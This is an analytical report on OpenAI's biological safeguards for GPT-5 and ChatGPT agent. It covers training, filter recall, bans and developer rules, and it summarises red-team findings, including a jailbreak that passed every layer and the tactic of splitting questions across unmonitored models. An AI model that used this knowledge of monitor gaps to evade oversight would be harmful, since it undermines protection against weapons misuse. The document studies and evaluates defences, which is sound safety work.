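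The fast model, gpt-5-main, still had some protection because OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models with safe-completions, a method that rewards a model for keeping its answer safe instead of simply refusing or complying. OpenAI credited this training when gpt-5-main did significantly better than GPT-4o on difficult requests for help with crime. OpenAI may also have run biological filters on gpt-5-main, even though it isn't on the list of monitored models.

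However, a weaker model is not necessarily safer, and gpt-5-main was much easier to jailbreak than gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI applied known jailbreaks to prompts about nonviolent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. At about 13 times the rate, the fast model's unsafe answers would be less useful in total only if they were, on average, less than a thirteenth as useful. This comparison is crude because the prompts were not specifically about biology, and answering more questions would not enable a model to diagnose a failed experiment if it lacked that ability.

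A second concern is that OpenAI could miss a pattern of questions split between models. It counted on detecting and banning people who kept asking dangerous questions, but the only conversations it promises in the card to scan are those with gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. If the attacker's simpler questions went to gpt-5-main, OpenAI's reviewers might see only part of the project. OpenAI listed as a remaining risk that someone could combine harmless-looking answers from several sessions, although it considered the risk low.

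This second concern seems more serious than the first. The fast model probably could not give a novice much of the help the threshold concerns, but its conversations could still show what someone was trying to do.

Reports of misuse do not show whether leaving out the fast models mattered, because they seldom identify the model. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) adds that most of the requests concerned poisons. Neither article specifies whether a fast model or a reasoning model answered. If a fast model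 did, the gap in coverage mattered in practice, but if gpt-5-thinking did, the monitoring itself had failed.

*OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) describes NBC News tests in which four OpenAI models, including gpt-5-mini, agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests. This model is probably gpt-5-thinking-mini, the only mini model that the system card lists for the API. If so, one of the models that failed was on the monitored list and had the full set of biological safeguards.

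### What the API documentation covers

Developers who use the API choose a model themselves, so they need to know which models trigger the biological checks. OpenAI's documentation page *Safety checks* refers only to "requests to GPT-5" and does not mention mini or nano. A developer could reasonably conclude that the checks cover the whole family, while a reader of the system card would conclude that OpenAI had promised them only for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

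The page's code examples use a GPT-6.1 model, but its text still describes the checks as applying to GPT-5. The examples suggest that OpenAI expects developers to identify their users when calling newer models too, but they don't show which of those models the biological checks apply to.

OpenAI is clearer about cybersecurity than about biology. Its *Cybersecurity checks* names one model classified as High and another classified as Critical, and states that the additional safeguards apply to API models with either classification. With a similar statement about biology, developers would know whether a small model such as nano was covered.

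### How OpenAI treated later fast models

After GPT-5, OpenAI called its fast models "Instant". It did not clearly bring one under High until May 2026.

| Model | Date | Treatment in biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | OpenAI treated "GPT-5.1" as High without distinguishing Instant from Thinking |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 2026 | No designation in the system card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Treated as High, the first Instant model to be |

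The November wording was misleading. OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in a document about both GPT-5.1 models, so readers had good reason to think that Instant was included. It became clear that GPT-5.1 Instant had not been included only when OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant the first Instant model it treated as High.

By then the line between fast and reasoning models had also become less clear. GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before answering, while a separate system called Auto chose between Instant and Thinking. The programmer Willison (2025) found this even more confusing than the routing in GPT-5. The case for exempting fast models was also weaker, since an Instant model could now do some of the reasoning that had set gpt-5-thinking apart.

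According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the fall of 2025. OpenAI's public documents show no such change. The November addendum kept the High treatment, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, says the company was treating its new coding model as High in biology "like other recent models". The Journal may have been describing an internal rating, or one for only part of the GPT-5 family.

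A month after the coding model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contained no assessment under the Preparedness Framework. Its only biology result was a perfect score on a set of difficult prompts, which measured how often the model avoided giving forbidden answers. The test did not measure how much the model could have helped someone who got past its safety training.

GPT-5.5 Instant's biology scores did not clearly support a High designation. OpenAI reported that the model beat the median expert on the virology test but fell below the expert benchmarks on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. It passed the tacit knowledge benchmark only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI gave no specific reason for treating the model as High in biology. For cybersecurity, it said it had judged the model by its performance at the highest reasoning setting, even though users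 would get the model at a low setting. The same approach may have influenced the biology decision.

The safety results were a stronger reason to monitor fast models. GPT-5.5 Instant had become worse at handling some artificial test prompts about biology, so OpenAI repeated the tests with its automated monitors on. The model and monitors together did significantly better than the model alone. This shows that OpenAI could not always rely on a fast model's training, though it doesn't show that gpt-5-main had the same weakness in 2025.

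OpenAI still varies its checks by model. Its help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, explains why some answers take longer or never appear. In a June 2026 version, OpenAI wrote that for GPT-5.6 the checks applied only to certain models. Users whose requests were delayed could retry with a faster model, though it might handle complex requests less well. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, so a High designation no longer meant that users of each model would encounter the same checks.

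## What safeguards did the designation bring into force?

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking with three main protections against biological misuse: training that teaches the model to withhold dangerous details, automated filters that check every conversation, and reviewers who can ban users. OpenAI's own figures show that the training and the filters each fail on a noticeable share of hard cases. Its argument that the protection was still enough depends on an attacker needing many answers over a long period.

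### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI designed the safeguards around two routes to severe harm. A novice might use the model to acquire a known biological threat, or to create and deploy one, and an expert might use it to create, modify and deploy known threats. Neither involves an entirely new kind of threat, and Johannes Heidecke said in June 2025 that the world had not yet reached the point of facing one, according to Fortune.

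OpenAI worked with outside specialists to map how someone might obtain or alter a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. It focused mainly on what it called critical steps, meaning those that an attacker cannot skip, that are common to several kinds of attacker (states, terrorist groups and individuals), and where AI's help could be central. OpenAI concluded from this work that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months.

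If that conclusion is right, reviewers have time to notice an attempt, and the safeguards can miss some dangerous answers as long as they stop anyone from collecting enough of them. The conclusion is more convincing for novices than for experts, who might need help with only one or two steps. OpenAI published neither the map nor the evidence for the time estimate. It acknowledged that the analysis depends on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and could change with the number and regulation of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

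OpenAI then sorted biological content into classes, which it used both to train the models and to build the filters.

| Class | What it covers | What OpenAI trained the models to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | Refuse |
| High-risk dual-use | Help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth, stabilization or deployment of a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine or drug | Withhold detailed, actionable help |
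| Low-risk dual-use | General explanations that would not directly equip someone for laboratory work | Explain |

The published high-risk class does not cover toxins such as abrin, because they do not replicate. OpenAI described these classes as only the most important parts of its scheme, so it may have unpublished rules for toxins. It is less clear how the safeguards covered chemical weapons, because the filters described in the two system cards screen only for biology. OpenAI's general rules against helping with weapons still applied to chemistry.

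### One question, several checks

If a ChatGPT user asks gpt-5-thinking why a virus they are growing in the laboratory has stopped multiplying, detailed help would fall into the high-risk dual-use class, whoever the user is.

gpt-5-thinking should explain in general terms what affects the growth of viruses, without diagnosing this user's experiment. Meanwhile, the filters scan the user's message, any calls to outside tools, and the final answer. A fast model called the topical classifier decides whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor works out which class the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. If gpt-5-thinking has written a detailed protocol, the monitor should block it.

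OpenAI's reviewers, who include experts on biological threats, may also notice a user who keeps asking for dangerous material. They can ban the user, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police.

### Training the model to answer safely

OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse, which works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The model refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious and fully answered the other.

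The method they developed at OpenAI for GPT-5, safe-completions, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests safer alternatives. In a second stage, it produces its own answers and gets a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. In an invented example for the virus question, a detailed protocol might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general explanation.

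Multiplying the scores rules out only answers that get a 0 for safety. A slightly unsafe answer, with 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would score 0.7 overall, higher than the fully safe explanation. The method therefore relies on the safety score falling steeply as an answer becomes more dangerous.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on 620 biology prompts, some of which only sounded dangerous. They compared two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. The versions were about equally safe, but the one trained with safe-completions was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. gpt-5-thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement.

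An AI grader rated 14.7% of gpt-5-thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This difference matters in biology, where the danger of an answer usually depends on how detailed it is.

OpenAI also used two sets of prompts to measure how often training alone made a model respond safely. One set came from people with PhDs relevant to biosafety who had attacked ChatGPT agent. The other resembled real use but consisted mainly of dual-use and weaponization requests.

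| Share of safe responses | Red-team prompts | Prompts resembling real use |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

On the red-team prompts, ChatGPT agent gave an unsafe response about 12% of the time and gpt-5-thinking about 8%. Both did better than o3, but OpenAI recognized that neither rate would be acceptable without further protection. gpt-5-thinking-mini did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking, possibly because it had less knowledge of dangerous material.

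### How much the filters catch

OpenAI described each filter by its recall, the share of relevant content it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | What OpenAI tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | A sample representing everyday traffic, with synthetic labels |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | Difficult cases that biology experts had labeled |

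OpenAI also reported a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both filters but did not define the term. It probably refers to how often a filter runs when it should, since the recall figures show that the filters are wrong far more often than once in a thousand times.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 dangerous prompts sent to ChatGPT agent can illustrate how the layers might combine, assuming each layer errs independently.

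- Unsafe answers from the model: 1,000 × (1 − 0.879) = 121
- Answers that the filters block: 121 × 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 97
- Answers that reach the user: 121 − 97 = 24

The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives about 15. On these assumptions, the filters cut the number of unsafe answers by about four-fifths.

The two filters work as one layer, because both have to succeed to block an answer. The monitor only examines answers that the classifier recognizes as biology. In this example, they catch about 80% of unsafe answers together, slightly less than the monitor would catch alone. With the classifier, though, OpenAI doesn't have to run a slow reasoning model on unrelated conversations, such as those about cooking or tax. The filters also scan the question and the tool calls, which gives them extra chances to catch unsafe content.

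It is unrealistic to assume that the model and the filters fail independently, because attackers keep whatever wording works. A request that the model wrongly treats as harmless may also get past the monitor, which applies the same classes of content that OpenAI used in training. A gap in those classes would weaken both. The number of unsafe answers that get through could range from none, if the filters fail only on other prompts, to all 121, if they fail on the same prompts as the model.

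This is why OpenAI worried most about universal jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker needs ten dangerous answers. At 24 successes per 1,000 attempts, the attacker would need about 420 attempts. The filters would block about 40 unsafe answers along the way, and reviewers would have a good chance of noticing. With a universal jailbreak that worked nine times out of ten, the attacker would need only about 11 attempts and might trigger almost no alerts.

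Even if the layers did fail independently, the product of these figures would not be a real success rate, because they come from different tests. The calculation requires the share of unsafe answers that the filters catch after an attacker has gotten the model to produce them. OpenAI measured the classifier on everyday traffic, where few people disguise what they are asking about, so 0.960 is probably too high for attacks. It measured the monitor partly on jailbreaks that had defeated an earlier version, so 0.838 may be too low for more ordinary dangerous requests. The red-team exercises are better evidence about the whole system because testers attacked the layers together.

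For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for ChatGPT agent and did not test them again. Reusing them is reasonable and expected under the framework. But gpt-5-thinking had a new way of partially answering sensitive questions, and the model was available to developers as well as ChatGPT users, so the July test results may not fully apply to it.

### The cost to legitimate users

About 26% of the content the topical classifier flagged was not about biology, but a false alarm at this stage only leads to a second check. A false alarm from the monitor can leave the user without an answer. In the monitor's test, about 35% of what it flagged did not belong to the dangerous classes. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous content.

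OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases, and precision also depends on how rare dangerous requests are, so the 35% does not mean that the monitor blocks a third of biologists' questions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 biology conversations are dangerous, and the monitor catches 84 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 999 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be false, even though 99% of harmless conversations would be unaffected.

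Precision also doesn't measure the effect on the scientists who may lose most from the safeguards. If a vaccine researcher asks for a detailed protocol in the high-risk class and the monitor blocks it, OpenAI counts the block as correct. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would block this researcher, who would need the separate access program that OpenAI was building for vetted life scientists.

OpenAI's leadership seems to have felt this tension too. The company had publicly promised to err on the side of caution, but according to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers.

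According to OpenAI's help page, by 2026 users could see a notice when OpenAI ran an extra check, though the notice does not by itself mean that they broke the rules. OpenAI also says that with two of the GPT-5.6 models, many risky-looking requests in a short time can lead to temporary checks on everything the user asks, including questions unrelated to biology.

### Account reviews, bans and the police

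Filters check one exchange at a time, so OpenAI also scans conversations for users who seem to be working toward a biological threat. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to decide whom to ban, and has further measures meant to catch people who return after a ban or use several accounts.

OpenAI tested this by sending two days of red-team conversations through its normal review process. The system queued every active red teamer for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but the testers were trying hard to get dangerous answers in a short time, and a real attacker could be more patient. The framework suggests measuring how quickly reviewers act and how many accounts a tester can create without detection, but the system cards include neither figure.

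OpenAI wrote only that it "may" notify the police in extreme cases. According to The Decoder's account of the Journal's investigation, OpenAI suspended the accounts of hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but reported none of them to the authorities. The law did not require it to. Many of those users may have just been curious, but a ban does not stop a dangerous user from turning to another company's model.

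OpenAI has since become more open about referrals. In October 2026, it announced that it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It gave no breakdown, so possibly none of the cases involved biology. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027 that may provide more detail (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

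### New conditions for developers

Enforcement is harder in the API, where OpenAI may not know whether a developer or one of the developer's customers is behind a dangerous request. Its main answer was a field called safety_identifier. A developer can attach a code to each request that stands for one user, such as a scrambled version of an email address. OpenAI can then tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI presented the field as new with GPT-5, although its help page explains that it replaced an older field with the same purpose. The bigger change was in what OpenAI could do with it:

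- **Delay:** OpenAI may hold back a flagged user's answer until the monitor has checked it.
- **Interruption:** It may run the monitor while the model is writing and stop the answer partway through.
- **Ban:** It may reject all future requests from that user.

Developers do not have to use the field, but if OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests, it recommends using it and may cut off a developer who declines. According to its *Safety checks* page, when a developer's requests repeatedly look high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends the developer's access to GPT-5. Seven days is short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI expects an attack to take. Because a company could lose access for all its customers, it also has a good reason to identify them.

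OpenAI blocks a developer's individual customer only when it is highly confident of a violation, but it cannot currently reverse a block, even a mistaken one. The block also works only if the developer stops that person from opening a new account. A dishonest developer could supply misleading identifiers, which is one reason OpenAI also looks for signs that developers are trying to get around its safeguards.

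OpenAI has agreed not to keep the model's answers for some business customers. It still screens those answers for dangerous biology and can act on what it finds. But reviewers cannot go back to them later, so a slow pattern of misuse is presumably harder to detect. For cybersecurity, OpenAI later added extra checks on individual requests from these customers.

OpenAI also reserved the right to ask developers for payment or identity information before letting them use gpt-5-thinking or gpt-5-thinking-mini. It already had a suitable identity check, which *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* describes as taking only a few minutes. Such a check makes it harder for a banned developer to return but reveals little about what a new developer intends.

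### Repairing the safeguards after release

OpenAI expected people to find weaknesses in the safeguards, so it set up a team to fix them. The team learns about possible jailbreaks from social media, ChatGPT's own traffic, and a bounty program that pays researchers to report them. It tries to reproduce each jailbreak and confirm that the filters missed it, then updates the filters. It may also change the safety rules or recommend retraining the model. Because the models run on OpenAI's servers, each fix applies to all users at once.

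The process works best for jailbreaks that someone makes public or reports. An attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret, and OpenAI would have to spot it in traffic that its filters had failed to flag. OpenAI promised to patch "all universal jailbreaks" it discovers but set no deadline. The framework suggests time to repair as a measure of success, but the cards do not report it.

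### Protecting the model from theft

None of these safeguards would stop someone who stole the model, especially the helpful-only version, and ran it on their own computers. The framework therefore sets a separate security standard for High models, and each card has a short section on security.

| The framework's High standard | What the cards describe |
|---|---|
| Regularly updated threat models, with internal and external assessments | A threat intelligence team |
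| Several layers of defense, including encryption and separated networks | Several layers of defense, including hardened infrastructure and limits on data leaving the network |
| Access only for staff who need it, with multi-factor authentication and regular reviews | Access control |
| Code reviews, supplier checks and more than one person's approval for critical changes | Nothing specific |
| Round-the-clock incident response, prompt repairs and simulated attacks | Monitoring, incident response and a program against insider threats |
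| Independent audits, with public summaries | Nothing |

The cards use almost the same wording that OpenAI used in June, before it treated any model as High, so readers cannot tell what the designation changed. Their brevity doesn't show that OpenAI failed to meet the standard, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses in detail. The omission of audits is harder to excuse, because the framework calls for public summaries of security findings, and OpenAI could have said, without helping a thief, who had audited its controls and whether it passed.

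### Why OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable

OpenAI argued that a user would have to question the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm, which in practice would require a universal jailbreak. It also argued that such jailbreaks would be hard to find and that anyone looking for one might be banned or reported to the police. OpenAI did not claim that its safeguards were unbeatable, but it expected to find and repair universal jailbreaks that became public.

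OpenAI also listed some narrower risks and gave a reason for accepting each.

| Remaining risk | OpenAI's reason for accepting it | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about what is dangerous, so the rules may let some of it through | The rules are cautious, so refusing harmless questions is the likelier mistake | Both |
| A user pieces together dangerous information from harmless-looking answers | Novices gained no significant uplift in the abrin and anthrax quizzes | Both |
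| Blocked content appears briefly in the agent's visible work | It is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm | ChatGPT agent |
| Scientists with less restricted access misuse it or fail to secure it | OpenAI vets them and sets strict conditions | Both |
| OpenAI cannot tell a malicious developer from a malicious customer | Automated and human checks help separate them | GPT-5 |

The reason for accepting the second risk is the weakest, because hour-long quizzes cannot show what someone might piece together over weeks. OpenAI relied on the same quizzes for GPT-5, even though the participants had used ChatGPT agent. The first reason is only partly reassuring, because cautious rules can block many harmless questions and still miss a danger nobody thought to include.

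The main argument also applies better to novices than to experts. An expert who needs help with a single difficult step might need only one successful answer, rather than a universal jailbreak or months of access, and the account might look unremarkable to a reviewer. OpenAI wrote that it had addressed misuse by experts before launch, and the model's training and filters apply to experts too, but its explanation of why the remaining risk was low mostly concerns persistent questioning.

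Most of the worrying requests that Pearl described were about poisoning, where one answer could also be enough to enable harm. A poisoner might kill one person or a few, far below the framework's definition of severe harm, so safeguards could satisfy the framework without preventing a murder.

OpenAI did not estimate the probability that someone would defeat the safeguards, or state how low it would have to be. The framework requires only that SAG be "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The framework also commits OpenAI to reviewing that judgment if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that the safeguards are not working as expected.

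## What did outside and government testers find?

Outside specialists and two government institutes attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards before each release, and most of them found weaknesses. OpenAI reported patching all seven universal attacks that testers found against ChatGPT agent. When it released GPT-5, it was still working to fix a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. The testers generally found the new safeguards stronger than earlier ones, but their results don't show how many other weaknesses remained.

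SecureBio had measured what the models could do. These testers tried to get past the protections.

| Testers | Target | Time or attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety | ChatGPT agent | Not given | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial weaknesses |
| UK AISI | ChatGPT agent | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
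| 19 people with biology PhDs | gpt-5-thinking (API) | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, three of practical use |
| Gray Swan participants | gpt-5-thinking | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes |
| FAR.AI | gpt-5-thinking (API) | 80 hours | Several partial weaknesses and a possible full bypass with poor answers |
| UK AISI | gpt-5-thinking | Not given | Several jailbreaks, one of which passed every layer |
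| CAISI | Both | Not given | No result published on biological safeguards |

### Red teaming ChatGPT agent

OpenAI recruited 16 people who had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had already attacked its reasoning models. They used a pre-release version of the agent with early versions of the filters. Each chose a scoring sheet based on one of the routes to harm in OpenAI's threat model and tried to get the agent to score as high as possible on it.

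The red teamers considered 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe. They thought the other 69 were safe but wanted OpenAI to review them, including 25 in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious. Only 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each of these, OpenAI either changed the filters or the product before release, or decided after a manual review that its rules allowed the content. OpenAI did not report how many cases fell into each group, so the number of real failures may be well below 16.

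At least 94 submissions therefore looked unsafe to a specialist but fell below OpenAI's thresholds. The two assessments may be consistent, since an answer can break the rules without giving an attacker much help. But OpenAI published neither the thresholds nor the number of hours the red teamers worked, so it is hard to judge whether 16 is a good result.

FAR.AI, a research organization that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. It found three weaknesses, each of which defeated some but not all of the layers. It also warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine the rest of the system. Even so, FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

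### Red teaming GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI ran three red-teaming campaigns on biological weapons with people who had PhDs or were working toward them. In the first, red teamers compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 and judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time (95% interval 53% to 67%), where 50% would mean no difference. In the second, they tried to get answers that were as complete as possible, measured against ten scoring sheets. The two models scored similarly, though o3 often gave slightly more information.

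These gains over o3 look smaller than those on OpenAI's fixed set of red-team prompts, where the share of unsafe answers fell by more than half. This may be because people can change their approach when an attempt fails. A prototype of the monitoring system was also running during these campaigns and may have hidden some of the difference between the models.

The third campaign most resembled a real attack. For ten days, 19 people with biology PhDs tried to jailbreak gpt-5-thinking through the API. About half had substantial experience jailbreaking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose the rest for their background in computational biology. They discussed their work in a shared chat and built on one another's discoveries. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Most reports contained some forbidden biological content, but OpenAI judged that only three contained information specific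 enough to be practically useful for developing a weapon.

That is one useful report for every 127 hours of work, or about three weeks for one person working full time. OpenAI wrote that its monitor would have blocked the content in all three reports. It did not explain why the prototype monitor had not done so. The final version may have been better, or the prototype may have recorded problems without always blocking them.

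Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, supplied far more attempts. Participants made 28,367 attempts on the same ten scoring sheets and filed 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%, or about one in 102. The system blocked participants once every four messages on average. If each attempt were one message, a typical participant would have triggered about 25 blocks per success.

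OpenAI sorted the 277 reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of these 60, and that the other two were scoring errors rather than jailbreaks. The monitor did worse in OpenAI's own test of difficult cases, where it caught 84% of the dangerous content. But 60 reports are a limited sample. If 12 of the 277 were successful bypasses, even a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. And because the groups were sampled equally regardless of size, OpenAI may have checked only a small share of the largest one.

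FAR.AI returned for 80 hours of testing over one week, this time through the API. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI found several partial weaknesses and one possible attack that bypassed the monitoring system but made the model's answers much worse. It found no jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. It also found one general-purpose technique that defeated some layers and could have extracted some information, though OpenAI expected that using it would lead to action against the account.

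Microsoft's red team tested for 18 kinds of harm, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 70 Microsoft specialists took part, and the team used automated tools to run nearly a million hostile conversations. It judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 on the most severe risks. Some attacks worked, but they took a lot of effort and generally produced material of only moderate severity. The published summary doesn't give a separate result for biology. Microsoft is also less independent than the other testers because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

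### What UK AISI saw and found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, worked with OpenAI for much longer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (12 September 2025) describes a collaboration that began in May and continued through both releases. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

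OpenAI gave the institute several things that an ordinary attacker would not have:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitors, which can show why a monitor allowed or blocked something
- test settings in which OpenAI had switched off some protections, including account bans

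This access let UK AISI find weaknesses much faster than an outsider could. The institute could look at the monitor's reasoning and try again without losing its account, while an outsider who fails usually learns only that something blocked the request. Its results therefore overstate what an outsider could do in the same time, but they are a better guide to what a patient attacker might eventually find.

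UK AISI started by testing o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing.

The institute then found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's safety training without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the forbidden content they produced, but one jailbreak got past every layer of protection. In the system card published on the day of release, OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched". OpenAI therefore seems to have released GPT-5 knowing of a way around all its automated protections.

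OpenAI argued that anyone developing this jailbreak would have set off numerous flags, leading to a review and eventually a ban. That is reasonable for an attacker who has to discover the jailbreak on OpenAI's own service, but less reassuring for one who learns it from someone else and can skip most of the failed attempts. UK AISI's testers could not test the claim directly because OpenAI had turned off bans for them. The best evidence for the claim is the two-day trial on ChatGPT agent, in which OpenAI's reviewers banned every active red teamer.

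OpenAI has not clearly reported what happened to this jailbreak. Its September post doesn't mention it specifically, and even after OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, the card still described the jailbreak as being patched. OpenAI had probably fixed it long before then and not updated the wording.

By September, OpenAI had received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI. It responded to them by changing the product, improving enforcement or retraining its classifiers. Some weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which allowed harmful content to pass without triggering any moderation. Testing the model or a filter on its own might have missed them.

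OpenAI also reported that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Toward the end of testing, finding a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. This is more informative than the number of patches because it describes how hard it was to find another weakness after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones. OpenAI did not publish how long each round took, which would have shown how quickly the difficulty was rising.

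### What CAISI did

CAISI, the US government's testing body, also had early access to both products. OpenAI gave it prototypes of ChatGPT agent to test the biological safeguards. OpenAI wrote that CAISI and UK AISI had both evaluated GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. But OpenAI published no CAISI findings about either product's biological safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found any problems or how serious they were.

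CAISI tested GPT-5 under a newly signed agreement covering joint research and evaluations before and after release. Its partnership with OpenAI dates from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the partnership was continuing under updated terms, which reflected directives from the Commerce secretary and President Trump's AI action plan. It isn't clear whether these were the terms OpenAI announced with GPT-5 or a later revision.

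The only CAISI finding that OpenAI described in detail was about computer security, not biology. CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of hearing about them.

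The user is the victim in that scenario but the attacker in biological misuse. A system could protect users perfectly from hijacking and still answer their questions about weapons, or the reverse. The discovery is good evidence of CAISI's skill and of OpenAI's speed in fixing a security flaw, but it doesn't show how well the biology filters worked.

### How much did the testers publish themselves?

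Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from OpenAI, which chose what to include. The two institutes confirmed that the work took place but left OpenAI to report the results. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, posted the day after OpenAI's account, confirms that OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' own posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same in three paragraphs and describes the findings only as "security issues".

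The institutes gave OpenAI's account some support by referring readers to it, since they probably would not have done so if they thought it seriously misleading. But neither published its own count of jailbreaks or its own judgment of whether the safeguards were good enough. They had been more open about an earlier model, OpenAI's o1. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the two jointly evaluated o1 before its release, and the UK institute posted about the evaluation in December 2024.

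Secrecy about the attacks is sensible because details could help someone repeat them. The political setting may also have mattered. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* noted that both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names that year, and that some experts wondered whether governments were giving safeguards a lower priority. CyberScoop took the collaborations as a sign that at least some of the work was continuing.

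FAR.AI published its own short account, which differs in emphasis from OpenAI's. In its autumn 2025 newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI wrote that it had managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" on GPT-5. It added that OpenAI had mitigated the weakness before release, and that the safeguards were stronger than those of earlier models such as o3.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI mentioned a possible attack that bypassed the monitoring but greatly reduced the quality of the answers, and FAR.AI may have meant the same attack. Read alone, OpenAI's account suggests that FAR.AI found no complete jailbreak that mattered, while FAR.AI's suggests that it beat the whole system. Neither account shows whether the degraded answers could still have helped an attacker, which is the main question. FAR.AI promised more information after a period of responsible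 disclosure, which gives a company time to fix a weakness before others learn about it.

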